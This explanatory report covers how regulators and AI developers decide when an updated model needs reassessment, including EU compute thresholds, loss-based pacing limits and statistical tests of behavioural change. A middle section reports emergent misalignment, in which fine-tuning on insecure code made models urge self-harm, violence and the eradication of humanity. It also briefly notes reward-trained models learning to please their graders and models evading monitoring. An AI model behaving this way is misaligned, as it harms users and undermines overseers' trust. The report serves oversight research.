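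According to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, the cost and paperwork of a new assessment often lead manufacturers to sell a model that never changes. Such a model can become less accurate as patients and clinical practice change. The proposed reform would introduce plans like the American ones, but they would cover only changes that a manufacturer can anticipate when it applies, and developers of novel AI devices often cannot anticipate them. Other countries may follow, since the International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalised principles for agencies that want to adopt such plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

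### Can anyone bound what a system will learn?

All these schemes assume that a provider can set limits on a system's changes before the system has learned anything new. Pacchiardi and colleagues, however, know of no technique that lets a provider calculate, before releasing a model, how far a given amount of fine-tuning could alter its behaviour, and they are sceptical that one will appear soon. With deep learning, the effect of further training depends on the new data, and in general nothing guarantees that a provider can anticipate that effect before seeing the data.

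A plan can work without a forecast, even though the objection to forecasting is sound. The manufacturer trains the new version, then measures it and discards it if it falls outside the limits. When the FDA authorised Fibresolve, nobody could have predicted which patients would get a different answer from version 2. The two versions turned out to disagree on about ten of the 300. The plan limited how much worse the answers could become overall, which didn't require anyone to understand how the new network would reach them.

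This reply holds only for what the tests cover, and small groups are a problem even when the manufacturer thinks to test them. In the Fibresolve study, 29 patients went through the fallback because they had no breathing measurement, and only eight of them had the disease. The program detected five of the eight, a sensitivity of 62.5%, with a confidence interval from about 31% to 86%. A limit on a group that small can't be enforced with much confidence. General-purpose models, which Pacchiardi and colleagues had in mind, are harder still to test because no fixed set of tests can cover all their many uses.

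Manufacturers also need time to test what a system has learned before it is used. Releasing four versions a year leaves plenty of time for this. A system that alters itself after every patient would have to save up its changes and have a program test each batch before release. The FDA is willing to consider plans for automatic updates, but it suggests that manufacturers define boundaries for the updates and discuss the plans with the agency early.

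Even when a limit is well tested, European law leaves open whether the provider "predetermined" the changes that stay within it. Suppose the recruiting tool adapts in ways that nobody predicted, but its accuracy and its treatment of each group stay within the documented range. On a strict reading, the provider did not predetermine those changes, because it specified only a range of results. Schnurr takes the more permissive view that performance changes from continued learning can qualify if the provider anticipated and assessed them and they stay within the limits of the risk assessment. The permissive reading seems better, because nobody can state in advance what a learning system will learn, so the strict one would leave Article 43(4) with almost nothing to exempt.

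The permissive reading still requires someone to check that the system has stayed within its limits. This is difficult with agents, which can accumulate memories and adjust their plans in response to results without a new release. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) identifies the line between anticipated adaptation and substantial modification as a particular problem for agents, and concludes that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. A range in the technical documentation would be of little use for such an agent.

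### The incentive to plan broadly

A provider does the work for its plan once and benefits from it at every later update, so it has good reason to make the plan as broad as the reviewer will accept. Two invented plans for the recruiting tool show how much breadth can vary. The first allows retraining every three months on applications for the same jobs, and allows release only if each group's chance of reaching the shortlist stays within two percentage points of the assessed version's. The second allows "updates needed to maintain or improve performance", which would cover nearly anything the vendor might do, so an auditor would have nothing to check.

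Customers may want a broad plan as much as the vendor does, because a customer such as a retailer does not have to arrange a new assessment when its retraining falls within the plan.

The FDA can limit broad plans in several ways. It asks for a small number of specific changes and ties each one to a test, so a broader plan requires more evidence. It also notes that some changes may be unsuitable for any device's plan. If a plan remains deficient, the agency can authorise the device on condition that the manufacturer withdraws the plan. Under the AI Act, a provider that assesses its own system does not negotiate its plan with a regulator, and a regulator might not read the plan until something has gone wrong.

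## Compute and capability steps as triggers for general-purpose models

A plan like Fibresolve's could not cover a general-purpose model, because thousands of companies may fine-tune the model for purposes its developer never considered. Regulators and developers have therefore looked for a single quantity that works for any model. The European Commission chose training compute, and in late 2026 leading American developers were debating a measure of how well a model predicts text.

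### The one-third rule

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk", must also evaluate and reduce the large-scale harms those models could cause. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to measure compute.

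Under the Act, a company can turn somebody else's model into a new one by modifying it, but the Act does not specify when that company becomes a provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat the company as a provider only if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The "indicative criterion" for such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the compute that trained the original model.

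If a modifier does not know and cannot estimate how much compute the original developer used, a fixed threshold applies. For an original model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²², because the Commission normally starts to treat a model as general-purpose at 10²³.

For many large language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

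C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) it trains on. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the original training takes 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold for systemic risk. The same formula gives the compute used for various modifications.

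| Training | Tokens | Operations | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 1 |
| Modification at the one-third threshold | 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 1/3 |
| Modification at the fixed threshold | 79 billion | 3.3 × 10²² | about 1/190 |
| Fine-tuning on a large specialist collection | 1 billion | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | 1/15,000 |
| Fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each | 3 million | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ | 1/5,000,000 |

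On Nvidia H100 chips running at half their peak speed, the billion-token fine-tuning would take about 236 chip-hours, or about thirty hours on a machine with eight chips. Reaching the one-third threshold would take about 1.2 million chip-hours. The law firm WilmerHale, in *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, considers the "significant change" standard particularly relevant to companies that repurpose models for health, finance or marketing, but nearly all of them would fall below the compute threshold. The Commission expects few modifications to qualify at present and calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking".

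The number of parameters appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, so for ordinary fine-tuning the rule compares amounts of data. A modifier reaches the threshold by training on a third as many tokens as the original developer did, whatever the model's size. The Commission wanted this result because a threshold set at a fixed number of operations would have taken less data to reach on a large model than on a small one.

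The fixed thresholds lack this property, and they are far stricter. In the example, a company that knows the original figure can train on 5 trillion tokens before it becomes a provider, while a company that cannot find out or estimate the figure can train on only 79 billion. A modifier therefore has good reason to ask for the figure, but the original developer has no such reason to provide it, because the stricter threshold applies to the modifier.

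Most companies that cross the threshold have to document only the modification and the data used to make it. If the original model has systemic risk, the modified model also counts as having systemic risk, so the company must also notify the Commission and take on the evaluation, incident-reporting and security duties of the largest developers.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It has promised to review them as technology changes. The one-third figure appears to have survived so far. The Commission's online summary still gives it, and in firmer terms than the guidelines. In the summary, modifiers become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third. Later answers from the EU's AI Office make the obligations of a company that modifies a model depend on both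 the level of modification and the company's control over the resulting system, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. The AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

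### Which operations count, and whose

The Commission had to decide which calculations are part of "training". If a model has no systemic risk, the provider counts only the operations that directly contribute to updating its parameters. For the systemic-risk threshold, the count also includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even data the provider discards. A provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute used to generate all 100.

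The compute count excludes failed experiments, even if they taught the engineers how to train more efficiently. It also excludes the compute used to train the "parent" model in distillation, a method in which one model learns to imitate another, usually stronger, model. A company could therefore give a small model many of a large model's abilities while reporting only a modest amount of compute.

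The Commission's treatment of a change also depends on who makes it. The Commission counts everything the original provider does after the main training run starts as development of the same model, however much compute it takes. The one-third rule applies only to changes made by others. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's own online service, it may be unclear which of them has modified it, and the Commission suggests looking at who controls the model's weights (its parameters). A provider that keeps the weights on its own servers might therefore remain responsible for how its customers' fine-tuning changes the model.

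The two compute thresholds leave a gap. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵, and another company then trains it further with 2 × 10²⁴, bringing the total above the threshold. Because the addition is only 22% of the original compute, the second company is not a provider on the figures alone and does not have to notify the Commission. If the original developer had done the same extra training, it would have had to notify the Commission within two weeks. The "significant change" standard could still apply to the second company, but only if someone noticed the change.

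### The case for compute

Compute is easy to check. A company can calculate it from the number of chips, the hours they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved, most of which appear in its cloud-computing records. The Commission accepts any method that the provider believes is accurate to within 30%. This wide margin hardly matters to a company whose fine-tuning falls short of the threshold by a factor of 5,000.

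Training compute is also known in advance, so the Commission expects developers to estimate the total before a large training run and to notify it then if the run will pass 10²⁵ operations. A compute trigger may help small companies even more, because a trigger based on capabilities would require every company that fine-tuned a model to test it for dangerous abilities just to find out whether the rules applied.

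Compute is a reasonable proxy for some of the duties, such as the copyright policy and data summary, because these concern data, and a modification that uses a third of the original compute will normally have used a great deal of it. The reasoning is weaker for systemic risk. The Commission argues that the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how such a large modification will change the risk, so the modifier should assess it. For smaller modifications, this approach relies on what the original provider foresaw. Whether that is enough depends on whether the effects of these modifications are small or at least predictable.

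### Small fine-tuning runs with broad effects

In early 2025, Betley and colleagues found a counterexample when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the assistant did not mention to the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. As Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, the fine-tuned model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated eradicating humanity. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

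If each example had 500 tokens, the same fine-tuning on the 70-billion-parameter model would use about one five-millionth of the original compute (last row of the table). The one-third threshold is more than a million times that amount.

The result was not peculiar to GPT-4o or to code, but researchers had measured it in so many ways that it was hard to compare models. In November 2026, Domingues and colleagues published a benchmark that applies one procedure to all of them. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on each of thirteen datasets known to cause the effect. They then measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, on questions outside the subject of the fine-tuning. If a model showed a behaviour at a rate r before fine-tuning and r′ after it, they scored the shift as

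Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

so that 0 means no change and 1 means that the model now misbehaves every time. A rise from 10% to 55%, for example, scores 0.5.

Averaged over behaviours and datasets, the shifts ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The shift was 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B. All the models trained on the same data, so by the formula above the 70-billion-parameter Llama needed about five times as much compute as the 14-billion-parameter Ministral, but its behaviour changed only about half as much. Across the eight models, model size had no clear relationship with the shift.

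The control experiments are stronger evidence against the proxy. For twelve of the thirteen datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained each model on the same prompts with harmless answers, using the same settings, and those models barely changed. A regulator who looked only at compute would see practically no difference between a harmful fine-tuning run and its harmless control.

Some of the largest numbers should be read with caution. Ministral lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect lost ability rather than a changed disposition. Qwen's near-zero score may be due to the fine-tuning method, which adds small trainable components to a frozen model and reached only part of Qwen's unusual architecture. Each combination of model and dataset also had only one training run. Compute is still a poor measure of behavioural change,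 since even models in the middle of the range shifted by about 0.2 after a tiny amount of training.

This does not mean the Commission set its threshold too high. Lowering it enough to cover fine-tuning on 6,000 examples would bring in almost every company that has ever fine-tuned a model, nearly all of which did so harmlessly, and would impose documentation and copyright duties that do little about a hostile chatbot. The behaviour closest to the Act's idea of systemic risk, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, also changed least in the benchmark, with no model's average shift above 0.18. Compute is a reasonable basis for deciding who has to keep records about a model, but finding out whether the model has become dangerous requires testing its behaviour directly.

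### What makes developers test their own models again

The EU guidelines do not specify how much a developer can change its own model before it must begin new tests. The Commission expects developers to assess risk throughout the model's life, and to do so more thoroughly at regular intervals and before key decisions. Developers have had to set out the details in their own safety policies.

The early policies relied on multiples of "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for improvements in training methods. In 2023, Anthropic committed to new tests after every fourfold increase and at least every three months. OpenAI's draft policy of the same year used a twofold increase. In 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The spread from two to six suggests that nobody had strong evidence for a particular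 multiple. A multiple is also a poor measure of improvement from better tools or longer reasoning, neither of which requires another large training run.

More recent policies rely on other signals. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework uses "early warning" tests with an alert level set low enough that a model should trigger the alert before it reaches a dangerous capability, even if it improves between rounds of testing. If progress speeds up, the company can test more often or lower the alert level. OpenAI's 2025 framework covered new frontier models, smaller updates that brought unexpectedly large gains, and changes in deployment that made an earlier assessment out of date. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI also described reviews at fixed stages, before a model moves from research to use by staff and again before its release, so these reviews happen however little the model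 has changed.

Anthropic's policy now includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and a forecast is enough to meet it. In a securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed in current ones. A forecast can trigger precautions early, but outsiders will find it harder to check than a test score.

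The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary route to compliance that the Commission published in July 2025, uses the last risk assessment as the baseline for judging change. Developers that sign its safety chapter submit a "model report" to the AI Office explaining why a model's systemic risks are acceptable. They must update the report when they have reason to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation. Further training, new tools or more computing at the time of use could do so, as could a serious incident or a better test that casts doubt on the old results. Developers must finish the new assessment before releasing a deliberate change of this kind. They must also update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model has not changed.

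This approach deals better with emergent misalignment than a compute threshold would. A developer that fine-tuned its own model on 6,000 examples and found it hostile would have to reconsider its report, however little compute it had used. But this depends on the developer running the test that reveals the hostility, and the word "materially" leaves it room to decide that nothing important has changed.

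California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. They must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new model of this kind or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. That phrase is close to the EU's term for changes to high-risk systems. The act does not say how much modification is substantial. Instead, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide. The legislature thus left the threshold to the companies it regulates, though outsiders can hold a company to the definition it publishes.

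### Perplexity as a yardstick

All these triggers lead to a test, a report or a precaution. In late 2026, developers began to discuss thresholds at which they would temporarily stop making models more capable. Any agreement between competitors to do this needs a measure they can all apply.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most of the intelligence of modern AI comes from training a model to predict a very large body of text, and that the many other techniques mostly put this intelligence to use. On this view, a good measure of prediction should show how far a company's AI has advanced.

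Perplexity is such a measure. Give a model a text of N tokens that it has not seen in training, and for each token record the probability p that the model assigned to it after reading everything before it. Then

loss = −(1/N) × [ln p(token 1) + ln p(token 2) + … + ln p(token N)]

perplexity = e^loss

If the model assigns probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 to three successive tokens, the loss is about 1.07 and the perplexity about 2.9. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.9 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Developers measure loss and perplexity on the pretrained model, before the later stages of training that turn it into an assistant.

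OpenAI measures loss on its own unpublished code, which it keeps out of the training data. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. By the time the loss had fallen to about 0.76, OpenAI's models were solving open problems in mathematics. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as in the formula, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1. A seemingly small change in loss can evidently matter a great deal.

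Pachocki wants developers to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman followed on 30 November with a broader proposal, reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Its limits would move over time, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one.

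Better training methods let developers get more from the same number of operations, so models below a fixed compute threshold gradually become stronger. Perplexity has an advantage over compute as a measure of progress because it measures the result of pretraining, regardless of how much compute the developer used. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a good candidate to be one of several measures for tracking progress. He also quotes a commentator who doubts that it is exactly right for pacing but prefers it to compute for this reason.

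### What a limit on loss would miss

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December by publishing the company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss "an excellent research tool", useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he thinks it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a developer rewards a model for good results. The Japanese news site oaoage gives some of Kaplan's figures in *Anthropic の研究* (2026), comparing OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's index of overall capability.

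| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The first two models have the same loss, but o1 is 15.5 points more capable. With a loss limit of 0.89, OpenAI could even have released o3 but not GPT-4.5, although o3 scores 12 points higher. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, but their index scores are 130, 133 and 140.

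Kaplan also objects that developers can change the measured loss by changing how they train the model or format the test. Each company also uses its own code, and repetitive code is easier to predict than varied code, so a loss of 0.8 at Anthropic does not mean the same thing as 0.8 at OpenAI. oaoage reports Kaplan's view that outsiders can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels. A common test text would help, but developers could train on it if they had it, so somebody independent would need to keep it secret and run the test.

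Kaplan also worries that if a limit kept developers from improving pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path", as The Rupture Brief quotes him. The concern is plausible, because a model trained on rewards can learn to satisfy whoever or whatever gives them. A limit that pushed developers toward reinforcement learning might slow progress but still make the resulting models harder to trust.

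Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, used open-weight reasoning models to estimate how much the limit would slow progress. Among models whose base versions had the same perplexity, scores on a general capability index still rose 52% as fast as scores at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The estimate was similar whether he measured perplexity on code, web text or other data. If the same held for the leading companies, a gain that now takes one year would take about 1.9 years under the limit (1.3 to 2.9 years across the interval).

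Ivanov regards that as an upper bound on the slowdown, because developers in his data were still free to improve pretraining, while under a cap they would concentrate on everything else. He is also unsure whether the trend in open-weight models holds for the leading closed ones. Even so, halving the pace would be a large effect for a single measure, so Kaplan's objections count more against relying on loss alone than against using it at all. Kaplan favours combining several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

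### Limiting research compute, or waiting

Compute limits could also apply to a company's activities instead of a single model. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would restrict the total compute that AI companies use to make models more capable. The limit would cover both pretraining and reinforcement learning, so developers could not avoid it by shifting effort from one to the other.

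It is hard to decide which work counts as improving capabilities. Westover and Sheffield note that counting everything an AI company does would be simple and hard to evade, but would also restrict safety research. They therefore exempt some kinds of work. They accept that their definition will still cover some harmless activities, because they think missing harmful ones would be worse. They also treat work that needs little compute as negligible, which is reasonable for slowing overall progress but a poor assumption for detecting dangerous changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on 6,000 examples was enough to cause such changes in GPT-4o.

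In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the AI industry to slow down. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that he asked for outside evaluators and for an exemption from antitrust law so that companies could coordinate on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he also proposed that a developer that has built a much stronger model wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

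This would delay one use of a new model, the one most likely to accelerate progress, and give people time to test the model before its successor depends on it. Unlike a cap, it would not forbid any level of capability. The delay would apply to every large step, so nobody would have to predict which step was dangerous.

A waiting period still needs a baseline and a threshold. If loss were the measure, o1 would not have counted as stronger than GPT-4o, and OpenAI could have used it immediately to help develop the next model. On Anthropic's index, o1 would have been 15.5 points stronger, and the parties would have to agree on whether that is "much" stronger. They would also have to decide how to treat a developer that releases several smaller improvements in a row, and whether to compare each new model with the developer's latest model or with the last one that completed the wait.

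## Measuring how much a model's behaviour has changed

Training compute and pretraining loss do not measure how a model's behaviour has changed, so measuring this requires comparing the old and new versions directly. For general-purpose models, a study by Pacchiardi and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre gives formulas for comparing both broad abilities and answers to individual questions.

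### Abilities and answers

To compare abilities, the tester gives each version a capability profile, a list of scores for broad abilities. Pacchiardi and colleagues use four cognitive domains and derive each score from how often the version succeeds at each level of difficulty. If the original model has the scores a₁, …, aₙ and the altered one has b₁, …, bₙ, the tester can measure the distance between them in two simple ways:

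L1 = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|

L∞ = the largest of |a₁ − b₁|, |a₂ − b₂|, …, |aₙ − bₙ|

Suppose one update raises a model's first score by 0.5 and a later update raises its second score by 0.5. L1 is 0.5 after the first update and 1.0 after both, while L∞ stays at 0.5. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer L1 because it accounts for every ability and adds up the effects of successive updates, as long as they do not reverse each other. But L1 treats a fall of 1.0 in one ability as equal to falls of 0.25 in all four, although the single large fall might matter much more. A regulator could guard against this by also limiting L∞.

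To compare answers, they suggest chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), a measure from *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025). Both versions take the same multiple-choice test, and the tester records the probability that each version gives to each option. Then

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

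Observed agreement is the probability that the two versions would pick the same option. For each question, the tester multiplies the two versions' probabilities for each option and adds up the products, then averages the result over all questions. Chance agreement is what two unrelated models with the same success rates would reach. If the versions give the correct option average probabilities of P₁ and P₂, and every question has m options, then

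chance agreement = P₁ × P₂ + (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂) / (m − 1)

CAPA ranges from −1 to 1. At 0, the versions agree no more than unrelated models of the same accuracy would, and at 1 they always choose the same option with complete certainty. Correcting for chance matters because two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions.

The two measures can give opposite results. Suppose both versions take a test of 1,000 four-option questions and answer each one with certainty. The original gets 500 right, spread evenly over the levels of difficulty, and the altered version gets only the other 500 right. Their capability profiles are identical, so L1 is 0. But they never give the same answer, so observed agreement is 0. Chance agreement is 1/3, which makes CAPA −0.5.

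Now suppose the original gets 800 questions right but fails the 20 hardest, and the altered version gives the same answers except that it solves those 20. CAPA is 0.94, close to its maximum, even though the altered version can now solve questions at a level of difficulty where the original failed every one.

A regulator worried about help with weapons would care most about the second change. An applicant to the retailer from earlier sections would care more about the first, since a recruiting tool can keep its accuracy while shortlisting different people. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore call the choice of measure "normative". They favour capability profiles for general-purpose models because the AI Act defines these models by their wide range of tasks, and no practical set of questions could represent all those tasks.

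That preference has a drawback, because a capability profile does not cover a model's dispositions. The version of GPT-4o that became hostile after training on insecure code might have kept much the same profile. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention adding a profile of the model's propensities, but leave it to future work.

CAPA has a less obvious problem as a trigger, because an unaltered model can score below 1 against itself. If a model assigns 70% probability to the right option and 10% to each of three wrong options on every question, observed and chance agreement are both 0.52, so its CAPA with itself is 0. A tester should therefore first compare the original model with itself and use that score as the reference point.

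Some evidence suggests that CAPA captures a difference with practical effects. Goel and colleagues found that models acting as graders gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. A regulator cannot infer from this finding how far CAPA must fall before a modified model becomes more dangerous.

### Reliable change in single answers

Developers usually report an update's effect as a rise or fall in an average score. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) examined two such averages by applying the reliable change index to the individual test questions behind them. Clinical psychologists use this index to decide whether a patient's improvement is larger than the questionnaire's measurement error, and Cacioli treated each test question as the patient.

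The test consisted of 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark, divided equally between physics, law, psychology and economics. Cacioli put each question ten times to Llama 3 and its successor Llama 3.1, and to Qwen 2.5 and its successor Qwen 3. The models answered with some randomness, so a version might get a question right in five runs out of ten, a success rate of 0.5. For each question,

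index = (new success rate − old success rate) / S

where S is the standard error of the difference, estimated from how closely random halves of the ten samples agree. A change counts as reliable if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

For the Llama pair, S was 0.085. A rise in a question's success rate from 0.5 to 0.6 gives an index of 0.1 / 0.085 = 1.18, which is within the noise. A rise from 0.5 to 0.7 gives an index of 2.35, which counts as a real change.

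| | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 37.0% to 38.6% | 44.9% to 47.7% |
| Questions that reliably improved | 11.0% | 15.3% |
| Questions that reliably got worse | 10.3% | 12.7% |
| Total reliably changed | 21.3% | 28.0% |

The gains of 1.6 and 2.8 points were the net result of much larger changes in both directions. The losses were concentrated in different subjects, with Llama getting worse at physics and Qwen at law. A law firm that upgraded Qwen because of its higher average could therefore have ended up with a worse tool.

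The exact percentages are less reliable than the overall pattern. For the Llama pair, 21.3% is 426 questions, but the paper's separate counts of improved and worsened questions add up to 591, which would be about 30%. The index also uses the same S for every question, including the many that show no random variation because a model always gets them right or always gets them wrong. For a question in the middle of the range, ordinary sampling theory gives a much larger error. With ten samples per version, a move from 0.5 to 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.21, so the index would be 0.93 instead of 2.35. Cacioli acknowledges that the single S is a simplification and reports that estimating it separately by difficulty increases the number of reliable changes overall. For questions near the middle, however, it should reduce the number.

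This objection is weaker for changes of at least 0.4, which are hard to attribute to sampling. These made up about 71% of Llama's reliable changes and 84% of Qwen's. If only these count, roughly 15% of all questions changed for Llama and 24% for Qwen. Cacioli also shuffled the version labels 1,000 times and found that chance could produce up to 299 declines for Qwen, more than the 254 observed. But swapping the labels turns an improvement into a decline of the same size, so the check seems to test whether gains outnumber losses and leaves open whether the losses are real.

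Most testers run each question only once. For the Llama pair, Cacioli compared the index with a single run at temperature 0, the setting at which a model always picks its most likely next token. The single run missed 179 (42%) of the 425 questions that had reliably changed. Of the 329 questions on which it did show a change, 83 (25%) had not reliably changed. These rates assume the index is correct, so any weaknesses in it affect them too. Running each question several times takes little compute, and Cacioli estimates that three samples per question would give a reliability of 0.9.

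All four models were small, with seven or eight billion parameters, and Cacioli ran them at reduced numerical precision. The more detailed analyses leave out 52% of the questions for Llama and 67% for Qwen, because both versions always got them right or always got them wrong. The pattern might differ with a harder test or larger models.

It would be useful to predict which answers an update will break without running every question many times. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) reports an attempt to do this across six updates and six benchmarks, in which no single signal worked throughout. The new model's confidence was the best predictor on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while comparing the two versions' probabilities worked better on harder mathematics and code.

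### Detectable changes and important changes

A reliable change is one that noise is unlikely to explain, but it may still be too small to matter. If a tester asks each version the same question n times and the success rate is near p, the smallest difference that counts as statistically significant is about

1.96 × √(2 × p × (1 − p) / n)

| Samples per version | Smallest significant difference at p = 0.5 |
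|---|---|
| 100 | 13.9 percentage points |
| 10,000 | 1.4 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.14 points |

A test with a hundred times as many samples can detect differences a tenth as large. A trigger that starts a review after any statistically significant change would therefore depend on the size of the test as well as the size of the change. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what models can report about their own computation, notes that with its more than eleven thousand paired trials, an effect far too small to matter would still be statistically significant. Such a trigger would also give providers a reason to run small tests, which are less likely to detect a change.

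The remedy is to decide in advance how large a change would matter. *Sequential Test for Practical Significance* (2025) calls the range of differences too small to matter the "region of practical equivalence". The invented rule for the recruiting tool sets such a range by requiring the retailer to repeat the fairness tests after a shift of more than two percentage points. Suppose the confidence interval for one group's shift runs from −0.9 to −0.3 points. The tool has changed, but by too little to trigger the rule. With far fewer applications, the interval might run from −6 to +4 points. The retailer would then have detected no change, but the group may have lost much more than two points.

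An equivalence test can show that a change is negligible by reversing the usual burden of proof. It assumes that the difference is at least as large as the margin, and rejects that assumption only if the data rule out a difference that large in either direction. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) applies this test to claims that a compressed model is "near-lossless". A small test can miss a real loss, so failing to find one does not support such a claim.

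Somebody still has to choose the margin. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* avoids the choice by reporting the smallest margin its data support. This could suit oversight well, because a provider could report, for example, that an update changed a behaviour by at most 1.3 points, and a regulator could decide whether that was too much.

Even a large change in an important behaviour may not settle whether a model has undergone a "substantial modification" under the EU AI Act. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) includes a sample report on a model that recommended urgent care in 29.0% of cases before fine-tuning and 10.8% afterwards. The report presents this drop as evidence of a possible substantial modification, but leaves the decision to lawyers.

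### Tests that can block a release

Software companies routinely run regression tests, which check that a new version still does what the old one did, and hold back the release if it fails. With AI models, much depends on what counts as failing. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, compare three rules. Each allows a new version to lose up to a set tolerance on any group of tasks or users:

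- A point-estimate rule releases the new version if its measured loss is within the tolerance.
- A no-detected-harm rule releases it unless the data show that the loss exceeds the tolerance.
- A non-inferiority rule releases it only if the data show that the loss is within the tolerance.

In a simulation with 512 examples per group, Zhang and colleagues made the new version slightly too harmful for one group, with a loss of 0.022 when the tolerance was 0.02. They then counted how often each rule allowed its release.

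| Rule | Harmful version released, 1 group | Harmful version released, 32 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 41.2% | 40.9% |
| No detected harm | 92.7% | 99.7% |
| Non-inferiority | 2.9% | 2.6% |

Under the no-detected-harm rule, noisier data make release easier. Testing more groups makes the rule worse, because testers who check 32 groups normally demand stronger evidence of harm in each to avoid false alarms. The simulated harm was barely over the limit, but the rule can also allow larger harms when data are scarce. If the true loss is 0.20, the tolerance 0.05 and the standard error 0.10, the no-detected-harm rule still releases the new version 56% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for the non-inferiority rule.

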